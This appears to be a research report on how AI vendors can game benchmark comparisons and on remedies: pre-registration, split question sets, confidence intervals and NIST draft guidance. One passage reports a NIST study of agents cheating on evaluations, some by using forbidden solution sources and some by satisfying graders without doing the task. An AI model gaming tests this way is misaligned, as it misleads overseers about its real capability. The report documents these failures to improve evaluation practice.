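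The plan settles several choices that a seller could exploit. Both systems must run with their default parameters, without tuning. The evaluators use recordings from the authority's own sites because public benchmarks may be contaminated or unrepresentative. They choose 1,500 faces, ten for each of 150 combinations of gender, age group and race. The evaluation does not cover whether to buy system B.

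The plan also has gaps that a careful commentator could catch in those two weeks. The evaluators will calculate five metrics for the whole dataset and for each of the 150 groups, which makes 755 comparisons. They intend to report where one system is "significantly" better, but do not specify a statistical test, a deciding metric or a correction for the number of comparisons. If the two systems were equally good, a test at the 5% level would be expected to find about 38 significant differences. The plan also requires a sampling error below 1% in every group, which looks unachievable with ten faces per group, because many snapshots of one person provide little information about how a system handles other people. It also contains an arithmetic error, since 1,000 hours of video at one snapshot per second would yield 3.6 million snapshots, not 360,000.

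These gaps matter less for a neutral authority than for a vendor. A vendor that registered the same plan could advertise whichever of the 755 comparisons favoured its product and truthfully say it had registered them all in advance.

The six cases can't show whether the protocol works in practice. Five are existing studies that Carro and colleagues fitted to the protocol afterwards, and the sixth is invented. They note that the researchers behind two of the real studies, one on false statements by GPT-3 and one on mathematical reasoning, never publicly registered a plan.

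### How much protection a revisable plan gives

Carro and colleagues let evaluators return to an earlier phase at any time, and consider deviations "completely acceptable" if the evaluators can explain them clearly. This flexibility is useful because a pilot may reveal that a harness marks correct answers as wrong, and evaluators should not have to keep using it.

The riskiest changes come at step 5.1, when the evaluators have seen the data and may still revise the analysis and define which tasks or data points to exclude. Suppose a developer's model and a rival model each get 350 of 500 questions right. After inspecting the answers, the developer drops ten questions as ambiguous, all of which only the rival got right. The developer's model now has 350 of 490 (71.4%) and the rival has 340 of 490 (69.4%), so a tie has become a two-point lead. The developer can declare the deviation and give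 a plausible reason for dropping each question, since most benchmarks contain some ambiguous ones.

A reader would notice the problem only by opening the plan, finding the change and working out its effect on the score. A standards body could make this easier by requiring the developer to publish the result of the original analysis next to the revised one. In the example, the reader would see both the tie and the two-point lead, and the developer could still correct a real mistake.

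*PREP-Eval* does not assign anyone to do this checking. Carro and colleagues say a body will be needed to maintain a repository, but they leave open who should receive and manage registrations. They also consider the protocol poorly suited to evaluations on very short timelines and to routine ones with well-established methods. Comparison tables for model launches are usually produced on short timelines. They may also look routine because the benchmarks are familiar, but the differences between harnesses and settings show that the methods are less established than they appear. Carro and colleagues do recommend the protocol where results serve as evidence in audits and external reviews, which is how a standards body would use them.

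### An audit with 147 amendments

The registered plan for Lu and colleagues' November 2026 audit changed many times. The audit examined how much a ranking depends on the scoring method. The systems in its main part extract relations from documents, for example that a certain person works for a certain company. Most were retrained copies of published research systems.

The researchers saved each system's predictions, then changed one part of the scoring at a time, either the scoring rule, the answer key or the threshold (the minimum confidence at which a relation counts as a prediction). Since the predictions stayed the same, any change in the ranking came from the scoring. In one comparison, they measured the gap between each system's performance on relations within a sentence and on relations across sentences. One system's gap was 0.031 larger than the other's under the original answer key,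 but 0.005 smaller, close to a tie, under a corrected key.

Across 57 such checks on 21 pairs of systems, the order reversed 13 times, and 12 of the pairs reversed at least once. That rate probably overstates the problem, because ten of the reversals came from one change, in which Lu and colleagues switched between each system's own threshold and a fixed value of 0.5. The fixed value lowered scores by 47 to 61 points for one family of systems, which learn their own threshold, so an evaluator who knew the systems would be unlikely to choose it. The other three reversals came from the corrected answer key, and changing the scoring rule caused none.

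Reversals were rarer in some other tasks Lu and colleagues examined. On another relation-extraction benchmark, a corrected answer key reversed 88 of 990 pairs, or 9%. In a German-to-English translation test, replacing one common metric with another reversed 3 of 120 pairs, and switching to a third reversed 10.

Lu and colleagues also prove that the order of two systems can't reverse if the lead is larger than the sum of their shifts in score. A change that moves each system by at most 4 points therefore can't reverse a lead of 10 points, but it could reverse a lead of 0.9 points. The reversal rates for these research systems may not hold for commercial chatbots, but this result applies to any pair of scores.

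Lu and colleagues kept an unusually open record of their audit plan. They froze the plan at 14:59 local time on 3 October 2026 and made the first entry in their change log two minutes later. By publication, the log held 147 amendments, each with a time and a verification record, and they had added a sheet summarising each amendment in one line. They also reported failed predictions, including one where they expected a correlation of at least 0.7 but found −0.96, which they attributed to a badly designed test.

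Readers need more than the word "registered" in the paper's title to know what the plan covered. The plan centered on three comparisons. The count of 13 reversals was not one of them, and Lu and colleagues label it exploratory. Some of the data existed before the freeze, since one comparison used older results and another included three training runs from September. For the latter, the plan named one statistic over 15 runs, but the significance test used a different statistic over three runs. Lu and colleagues disclose the mismatch and downgrade the result to preliminary.

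A company selling one of the systems would have less reason to be so candid. An outsider checking its log would have to work out, for each of the 147 amendments, whether the company had already seen results that the change would improve.

### What happened to registered clinical trials

Medicine has far more experience with registration. Many countries, including the United States, legally require researchers to register clinical trials and specify their outcomes, the measurements they will use to judge a treatment. A trial normally has one or two primary outcomes, which determine its main conclusion, and more secondary ones. A company that registered one deciding benchmark and several others would be doing much the same thing.

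In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether researchers reported the outcomes they had planned to measure. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015, comparing the outcomes in each published report with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. Goldacre and colleagues counted a declared change as correct reporting.

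Even by this lenient rule, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The trials' authors correctly reported 76% of their 97 primary outcomes and 55% of their 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them, an average of 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted 756 discrepancies in total, including planned outcomes that were missing or had moved between primary and secondary.

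Some of these were surely oversights, but an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite suggests that the changes often helped the authors. It covered 27 studies of the same kind, and in the median study 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies examined the effect on the results and found that the switch favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

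Registration was still useful, because without the earlier plans nobody could have found the discrepancies. Carro and colleagues also cite research in which pre-registration tended to reduce false positive results. But nobody in the trials had the job of comparing the two documents. The work is slow, and took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. A second researcher and a senior academic also checked each assessment.

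Journals also often didn't tell readers about discrepancies that had been found. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23, with a median delay of 99 days. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The former said it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a trial's main results.

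### Who would check an AI company's plan

Reviewers at journals and conferences are the obvious people to check academic work on AI. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences encourage or require registration, and that reviewers ask whether the authors shared their model and prompt specifications in advance and how many configurations they tested. COMPare gives reason to doubt that journals can be relied on for this. In any case, a company publishes its comparison table on its own website, where no reviewer sees it first.

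A standards body could compare results with the registered plans, and much of this work would be easier than in medicine. Goldacre and colleagues had to search long reports for outcomes that the authors sometimes described in different words. If companies submitted plans and results in a fixed format, software could compare the version identifiers, settings, number of runs and list of benchmarks within seconds. People would still have to judge whether a company had a good reason to drop a question or change a harness.

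The body would also need to hold the plans itself. The Open Science Framework lets researchers keep a registration hidden, and PREP-Eval allows private ones. A company could therefore register ten comparisons with different rivals and settings, run them all, and reveal only the plan behind the best result. This would be best-of-N selection again, even though every document was genuine and correctly dated. If companies had to submit every plan to the same body, that body would know about all ten and could publish a notice when a company missed its own deadline for reporting one of them.

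## Why registration is weaker when the model can be run first

A company can also choose a favorable comparison before it registers anything. Researchers who register a clinical trial have not yet treated the patients, so they can't write the plan to suit the results. An evaluator who compares two commercial models can see the results first, because both models are already on sale. A call to a model takes seconds and costs cents, and outsiders don't see the private runs. The evaluator can run the whole comparison many times and register the version with the best outcome as the plan.

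*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, by Michelle Vaccaro of MIT, argues that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap. High costs used to keep researchers from trying every variant, and now registration has to provide that restraint. Vaccaro is responding to economists who use language models as stand-ins for people and see little benefit in registering an experiment that "costs $1 and 30 seconds" to run. Researchers already register meta-analyses, which combine published studies, although anyone can reanalyse those studies for free.

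The parallel with meta-analysis is imperfect because combining dozens of studies takes far more work than running another prompt. Vaccaro also considers conventional benchmarks less vulnerable than behavioural experiments, since the benchmarks' questions and metrics are fixed. Fixed questions and metrics offer less protection in sales comparisons, where the seller still chooses the harness, prompt and thinking budget.

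### A comparison decided before registration

Suppose a developer's evaluator compares the developer's model with a rival's on 500 questions. Both models get 70% right in the long run, whatever the configuration. The evaluator privately tries 20 configurations on both. As in the earlier question-by-question test, the gap between the models has a standard error of 2.05 points, and a lead above 4.0 points is significant.

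If the 20 gaps are uncorrelated, the largest gap in the developer's favour averages 2.05 × e(20), or 3.8 points, and the chance that at least one configuration gives the developer a significant lead is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. Gaps measured on the same questions are usually correlated, which reduces the gain. At a correlation of 0.5, the largest gap averages 2.7 points.

The evaluator now registers the winning configuration, predicts that it will lead and runs it again. The result depends on whether the first gap came from luck in the models' answers or in the choice of questions. Wang (2025), a researcher at Meta, calls these prediction noise and data noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Rerunning the same questions changes only the prediction noise.

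For the uncorrelated case, the average lead in the registered run would be:

| What the evaluator runs after registering | Answers never vary | Prediction noise is half the variance | Prediction noise is 80% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same configuration, same questions | 3.8 points | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Same configuration, fresh questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the models give the same answers every time, the registered run will reproduce the gap. The evaluator can date the plan truthfully, follow it exactly and see the prediction come true even though the two models are equally good.

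Commercial models rarely behave so predictably. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise, so data noise made up less than about 20% of the variance. So if the evaluator in the example ran each configuration only once, most of the selected lead would disappear on a rerun.

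But an evaluator can get around this by averaging many runs per configuration. Wang recommends averaging because it makes smaller real differences detectable. In the last column of the table, it would shrink the widest gap from 3.8 points to about 1.7, nearly all of which would repeat in a new run. The test would also be more sensitive, so a lead of 1.8 points would be significant. The evaluator would still have a 40% chance of finding a significant lead somewhere among the 20 configurations, and this time the lead would survive the registered run.

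The example also assumes that no configuration really favours either model. In practice some do, and if an evaluator finds one, the favoured model's lead will persist even on fresh questions.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose a way to make the results unavailable again. Their protocol has four steps:

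1. The researcher develops the method on current models, with as much trial and error as needed.
2. The researcher registers the full method, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits until a company releases an eligible model.
4. The researcher runs the registered method on the first such model and reports the result.

A prompt that pushes one model towards a desired answer often fails on another, and the protocol relies on this. The researcher can still manipulate today's models, but can't check whether the same prompt works on the model whose results will count.

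The rule for which models are eligible has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits such as a price per token, a minimum benchmark score or a maximum share of invalid answers. The plan should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family or the first eligible model fails the checks.

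They tested the protocol on two tasks in which they knew the true answer, so that any effect had to be false:

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 reviews from 2020, before public chatbots | 100 pairs of consecutive days from users of a diet app |
| Question to the model | Did a human or an AI write this review? | On which day did this person eat fewer calories? |
| True value | 0% written by AI | The second day is lower in 50% of pairs |
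| What counts as a false effect | At least 3% labelled "AI" | At least 53% labelled "Day 2" |
| False effects with a later model to test | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, absent in the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

An unscrupulous researcher would want to show that AI writes many reviews, or that a diet programme between the two days worked. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations that might help produce these results. One prompt asked the model to consider evidence for the desired answer, and another described the diet programme as promising. Other configurations added examples, changed the sampling settings or presented ten items at once. They ran the configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, 14 released before the plan was registered and six after.

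The main measure is the mitigation rate. Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c produces a false effect on model m, and 0 otherwise. The mitigation rate is the share of cases with H(next model, c) = 0 among those where H(m, c) = 1 and a next model exists. If the next model gives no valid answers under that configuration, the one after it takes its place.

Thomas and colleagues also considered a more strategic researcher, who registers either the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model or the one that has worked most often so far. The mitigation rate was at least 60% with either strategy. It was at least 50% if the researcher restricted the plan to a single provider, hoping that its models resemble one another, though some providers had few cases. The rate stayed high at most other thresholds for a false effect, but not at very low ones.

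For the registered test, the researchers used the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on GPT-5.4, the last model on their list before registration. One was for the reviews and six were for the diaries. Six of the seven failed to produce a false effect on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model after registration.

### How much chance explains

In the published results for the diaries, 44 of 184 valid combinations of model and configuration (24%) show a false effect. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it produced one on the next model 27% of the time. A configuration that had produced a false effect was therefore hardly more likely than any other to produce one again.

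The low threshold probably explains this. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of runs. It would therefore have a mitigation rate of about 69%, close to the 72.7% in the experiment. Thomas and colleagues note that a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, which only two of the 44 false effects reached. The diary results mainly show that lucky results don't repeat on a new model. That is useful because a selective evaluator exploits luck, but the results provide little evidence about prompts that really bias a model.

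The reviews are more informative about such prompts. 12% of valid combinations showed a false effect, but the rate was 26% when there had been a false effect on the previous model, so some manipulations evidently carry over from one model to the next. For instance, when models received ten reviews at once, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 each labelled 3% as AI-written, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13%.

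To check whether the safeguard also hid true effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. They compared how often the next model confirmed an effect with how often the same model confirmed it on resampled pairs. The two rates were similar, with overlapping confidence intervals at every effect size. This test used the same 53% threshold, so it doesn't show how well the protocol would detect small effects under a stricter one.

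Thomas and colleagues object to the simpler alternative of waiting for a newer model without registering anything, because the researcher could then search for a configuration that works on that model. Four of the six later models still showed a false effect under at least one of the 11 configurations. Registries have some defences against a researcher who registers all 11 privately and reveals only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes linking similar plans that arrive within days of each other. These measures don't detect a researcher who makes many private runs and then registers a single plan.

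A registered rule should specify whose release date counts, because sources can disagree. OpenRouter's *xAI* (2026) and Thomas and colleagues both give 31 March as the release date of Grok 4.20. But according to the *Release Notes* (2026) of SpaceXSI, which makes Grok, the model went live on 10 March, 15 days before the study was registered. There is no sign that the researchers used it early, and the result barely depends on the date. If Grok 4.20 counts as an existing model, the next eligible one is Claude Opus 4.7, and four of the five configurations that had produced false effects on Grok 4.20 failed on it. However, a company with money at stake could exploit the same ambiguity.

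The study covers only two tasks, each with two possible answers and 100 items. Thomas and colleagues say that other kinds of tasks and analyses remain to be tested.

### Why the protocol fits vendors poorly

Nobody has tested this protocol on sales comparisons, so its value there is an inference. The researchers in the experiment use a model as an instrument. The reviews or diaries stay the same when a new model replaces the old one, so the new model can check the original claim. In a sales comparison, the model is what is being measured, so a test of the next two models can't confirm a company's claim that its current model beats a rival's by four points.

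The developer can also run the registered configuration on unreleased versions of its next model for weeks, pick the version that does best and decide when to launch it. Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena show that a developer may have many candidates to choose from. An outside researcher doesn't know what "the first eligible model released after registration" will be, but its developer may already be running it.

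The protocol would still offer some protection. If a developer registers its configuration before a rival's launch, it can't have chosen that configuration based on how poorly the rival's model scored. It could still have chosen the configuration because its own model does well with it. It could also abuse the eligibility rule, for example by setting a price limit just below what its strongest competitor charges.

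Waiting for new models also delays the comparison. Thomas and colleagues calculate that someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model from any of the four providers. A comparison needs at least two new models, often from particular companies. After the registration on 25 March 2026, it took 55 days, until 19 May, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to each release an eligible model. A buyer who has to choose this week needs results for models already on sale.

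The protocol would suit an independent evaluator better. The evaluator could register one method and apply it to every eligible model from then on, which would give each new model a score that nobody had picked after seeing the results. Developers could still read the published method and train their models to do well under it.

### Remedies that work on today's models

Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose their earlier attempts when they register. On the proposed form, they would state how many prompt versions they explored, which models they tried and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. They would also have to confirm that they have not begun collecting data for the registered test. For studies with several stages, they could register rules in advance, such as switching to harder questions if pilot scores exceed 90%.

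In the worked example, a reader who knew about all 20 configurations could divide the 5% significance level by 20, a standard adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. A lead would then have to exceed 6.2 points instead of 4.0. But the evaluator supplies the number of configurations, and Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie. The argument for disclosure is that a written statement makes lying riskier, especially if researchers also share their raw outputs. A standards body could strengthen disclosure by requiring companies to keep logs of every run, though it would have trouble noticing if a company left one out.

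A company could also report results for many configurations instead of one. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much freedom researchers have when they choose a single configuration. The study used 18 models to label texts for 37 social science tasks, with five to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. In 94.4% of the cases where human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

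With so many combinations, chance alone would produce a false effect fairly often. But the average false positive rate for a single model was between 26% and 33%, well above the 5% expected at the significance level used, so the models' labels were also biased. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering all the configurations and reporting the results for each, so that researchers couldn't choose among them afterwards.

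Vaccaro similarly suggests registering a whole set of models, prompts and settings, along with a rule for combining the results. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are subject to anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. The experiment combined nine models with different prompts, questions and ways of presenting the number, for 2,430 versions. The anchoring index, which is typically 0.3 to 0.6 for people, ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have reported a strong effect, no effect or a reversed one, depending on which versions they chose.

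In the worked example, two equally good models would have an average gap close to zero over all 20 configurations. But the seller must not choose which configurations to include after seeing the results. If it reported only the five most favourable and called them a robustness check, the average lead would still be about 2.5 points. Running every configuration is also expensive for agents that work on long tasks, and the average may include configurations that no customer would use.

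If someone draws 500 new questions after the company registers its configuration, the chance of a significant but false lead in the worked example falls from 40% to 2.5%. A study by Xu and colleagues gives an idea of how much of a winner's score disappears on questions that weren't used to choose it. They split benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, and the top model's score was off by 2.4 points on average. They note that selection has this effect on private benchmarks too, because it arises from chance and doesn't require anyone to have seen the questions.

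Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did something similar with prompts for mathematics and law questions. Their main estimates are that reporting the best prompt overstates performance by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. But they compare the best prompt with a weighted mixture of prompts, so part of this difference reflects a real difference in performance. They also repeatedly picked the best prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half, which allows a cleaner comparison. Those scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the best prompt's scores on the questions used to choose it.

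The new questions have to come from a source the developer can't search beforehand, so an organisation normally has to keep a secret supply. New questions also don't remove a real advantage, such as a prompt format that suits the developer's model and confuses the rival's, because the format will have the same effect on them.

A third party could address this by choosing the configuration. The seller could still run 20 configurations in private, but it would gain nothing unless it could influence the choice. The third party might ask both companies for acceptable configurations and draw one at random after both have fixed their model versions. In the worked example, the expected lead would then be zero, even without fresh questions. If some configurations really favoured one side, each company would have an incentive to propose those that favoured its own model, so the third party would have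 to limit the list or take equal numbers from both.

A neutral party would also have to decide what the comparison should measure. A score in a common harness is more useful to a buyer who will build a product around the model, while a score in the maker's own harness is more useful to a buyer who will use the maker's coding tool unmodified.

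## What official guidance on benchmark evaluation asks for

Official guidance on how to make these decisions is recent and mostly unfinished. In the United States, the main text is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST published it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, but it also invited comments from people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

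### The practices in NIST's draft

The draft has nine practices in three stages. The table lists the ones most relevant to a fair comparison, as described in Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) and Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

| Stage | Practice | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and benchmarks | 1.1 Define objectives | Begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results |
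| Objectives and benchmarks | 1.2 Select benchmarks | Document what each benchmark measures, and whether it tests the objective directly or only a stand-in for it |
| Running the evaluation | 2.1 Design the protocol | Aim for comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled costs, decide how far to optimise performance, and document the settings |
| Running the evaluation | 2.3 Track results | Keep track of results over time |
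| Analysis and reporting | 3.1 Analyse statistically | Report the uncertainty of each score, for example as a confidence interval |
| Analysis and reporting | 3.2 Share details and data | Consider publishing results for each question as well as totals; releasing transcripts is an "emerging" practice |
| Analysis and reporting | 3.3 Report qualified claims | Avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested |

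Practice 1.1 comes closest to pre-registration, because evaluators are supposed to settle the objective first. But an objective such as "compare coding ability" doesn't specify the rivals, harness or prompts. Neither NIST's announcement nor the comments mention a step where evaluators would submit their settings to an outsider before the run. A developer could therefore describe its winning configuration in full without mentioning the others it had tried.

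Practice 3.2, on publishing results for each question, would be the most useful to a sceptical reader. With these results, anyone can compare two models question by question, or recalculate the scores after a developer dropped some questions as ambiguous. But evaluators need only "consider" publishing them.

Agents sometimes succeed at a task without doing what it was meant to test. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of NIST searched the centre's records for such cases. They found some in which the agent had taken the solution from a place it wasn't supposed to use, and others in which it had satisfied the automatic marker without fulfilling the purpose of the task. On two public benchmarks, each type of cheating accounted for successes in 0.1% to 0.3% of the records. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, the figure was 4.8%. These figures are lower bounds.

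A few tenths of a percent will rarely change a ranking, but almost five percent could, especially if one evaluator disallows these successes and another counts them. Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes in the tasks and give agents clear rules. They also want the field to agree, benchmark by benchmark, on what agents may use. That would help with published tables, since companies often test their own agents separately. Smith reports that NIST considers one of these choices, internet access, particularly consequential.

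NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2. An international guide from July 2026 still cites the initial draft, and NIST has since released drafts on other subjects. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of AI systems. The comment period ended on 6 October. A buyer's tailored test is harder for a developer to prepare for than a well-known public benchmark, but organisations that tailor their tests differently can't compare their results. A seller that designs its own assessment also has more choices to exploit.

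CAISI, the centre behind AI 800-2, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its latest request for comments, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dates from 24 November and is about uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

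### What commenters wanted to change

The Princeton researchers mainly object that benchmark evaluations measure accuracy and neglect reliability. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks in a single run. The first always fails the same 30 tasks, while the second has a 70% chance of success on every task. After five runs, the first agent will have succeeded every time on 70 tasks and the second on only about 17 (0.7⁵ is 0.168). A company could work around the first agent's failures by giving those 30 tasks to people, but it couldn't do this with the second because it wouldn't know in advance which tasks the agent would fail.

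The researchers therefore want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. In the draft, the number of trials is one of many settings, and evaluators weigh it against cost. The researchers ran every task five times. They also recommend rewording prompts and changing the data format to see whether the results hold up. These measures would make it harder for a seller to advertise one lucky run or prompt. However, the researchers use twelve reliability metrics, and a seller could still pick the most flattering one unless it had named the deciding metric in advance.

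They add a warning about faulty answer keys. An agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known marking errors from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, almost all the agents' predictability scores improved. (Predictability here means how well an agent can tell which tasks it will get right.)

A group of 18 civil rights and civil society organisations was more concerned with the choice of benchmark. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how the National Fair Housing Alliance tried out the draft by testing whether several language models steered homebuyers towards different houses because of their race. The Alliance concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage, when evaluators decide what to measure. The organisations want NIST to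 recommend explicit tests for discrimination in areas such as housing and lending. Most existing benchmarks can't detect it, so a comparison that treats every model equally may still leave out what a housing agency most needs to know.

The alliance also found that its automatic scoring had missed faulty prompt templates, which staff noticed only by reading the raw data. In addition, it used another AI model to judge the answers, and that model's maker could withdraw it at any time. An evaluator would then be unable to score next year's models in the same way as this year's.

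*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by the Box Commons, a small organisation that works on AI credentials, observes that the draft has no advice on when to repeat an evaluation. It also argues that more is at stake when a result decides whether a product receives a certificate, so the evaluator must be independent, the pass mark must be fixed, and someone must track who handled the evidence. A standards body that policed sales comparisons would need similar safeguards.

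### Two kinds of accuracy

NIST did finish a companion text on statistics, AI 800-3, titled *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes two things that a benchmark score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that could have been included. Sales claims are nearly always about generalised accuracy, since customers need answers to questions other than, for example, the 198 in GPQA-Diamond.

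The two need different error bars. Let p_i be the probability that a model answers question i correctly, and suppose an evaluator asks each of n questions K times. The standard errors are then

benchmark accuracy: √( W / (K × n) )

generalised accuracy: √( (W/K + B) / n )

W is the average of p_i × (1 − p_i), which measures how inconsistent the model is when asked the same question repeatedly. B is the variance of p_i, which measures how much the model's chances differ between questions. Repeating each question reduces only the part that comes from W, so the evaluator has to add questions to reduce the part that comes from B.

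For illustration, take a model that scores 77% on 198 questions, with W at 0.05 and B at 0.127:

| Trials per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 2.5 points |

A developer that runs the test 100 times can truthfully publish a tiny error bar, but the error bar applies only to those 198 questions. The table describes one model's score. If an evaluator compares two models question by question, much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out.

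Keller and colleagues analysed 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, shows wider intervals for generalised accuracy than for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The usual shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n, gives an interval that is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

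The researchers also tried generalised linear mixed models, a statistical technique that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. It produced similar scores with narrower intervals but required more assumptions about the data. It also showed that the difficulty labels supplied by GPQA-Diamond's question writers are weak predictors of which questions are hard for AI models.

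Evaluators can also use the technique to decide where to spend money. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading small tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, their results varied less across trials of the same question but more from question to question. To get a more precise score, an evaluator would gain more from adding questions to the table task and from running more trials of the fallacy questions.

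### A win that disappears

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives an example in which one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87. The 95% confidence interval for the first score runs from 74% to 89%. By the same method, the interval for the second runs from 79% to 92%, so there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better.

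Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so overlap is only a rough guide. But a direct test gives the same answer here. If the scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is 5.0 points, and a lead must exceed 9.9 points to be significant at the 5% level.

Comparing the models question by question doesn't make the win statistically significant either. In the best case for the second model, it answers correctly every question the first does, plus four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favor either one. All four would favor the same model one time in eight, well above the usual cutoff of one in twenty.

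If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the second model's four-point lead in benchmark accuracy is real, but it is weak evidence of how the two would compare on another 100 questions of the same kind.

### The international network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations that, according to NIST (2026), reflected much of the American centre's work. In July 2026 they published *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators that explicitly builds on AI 800-2. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do when answering questions. It does not cover agents, although many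 sales tables now rely on agent benchmarks.

For comparisons, the guide separates how a model produces answers from how evaluators mark them. The same graders should always mark every model, using the same criteria. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may be a poor test of another.

This is reasonable, but a biased evaluator could still spend three weeks improving the prompt for one model and an afternoon on the prompt for its rival. The guide has no explicit rule that evaluators must make an equal effort for each model. Instead, they should document every change, its reason and its effect, and keep records of the settings they discarded. Anyone who saw those records would notice the difference in effort. A standards body could require equal effort by giving every model the same number of prompt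 revisions or the same computing budget.

The most concrete advice concerns the questions. Evaluators should divide them into three sets with no overlap:

- two to five questions for a first look at how the model behaves
- typically 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
- typically 20% to 30% for the final score, which they should not look at during tuning

The network calls tuning on the same questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise, however. On a 500-question benchmark, only 100 to 150 questions would remain for the final score, and at 70% accuracy its standard error would rise from 2.05 percentage points to between 3.7 and 4.6. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and on a large benchmark an evaluator can tune on a much smaller share.

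The guide also advises evaluators to keep full logs of every run, including the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. It advises them to label each log to distinguish debugging and development runs from the final test. An auditor would need these records to count how many configurations somebody tried, but can use them only if the evaluator hands them over.

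To catch models that a provider serves in a degraded state, the guide advises evaluators to check whether their first results are broadly consistent with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and to investigate large discrepancies. This advice could make evaluations less independent. Evaluators who investigate only when a score is lower than the developer's will tend to report scores closer to the developer's, which may be the best of many attempts. The guide also assigns this check to the set of two to five questions, where each question is worth at least 20 points, so the check can reveal only a gross failure.

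In the guide's list of terms, the network calls pre-registration best practice and defines it as evaluators writing, reviewing and approving their planned experiments and draft reports before they start work with the model. The main text doesn't include it as a step, and unlike PREP-Eval, the guide doesn't set out what to register or when.

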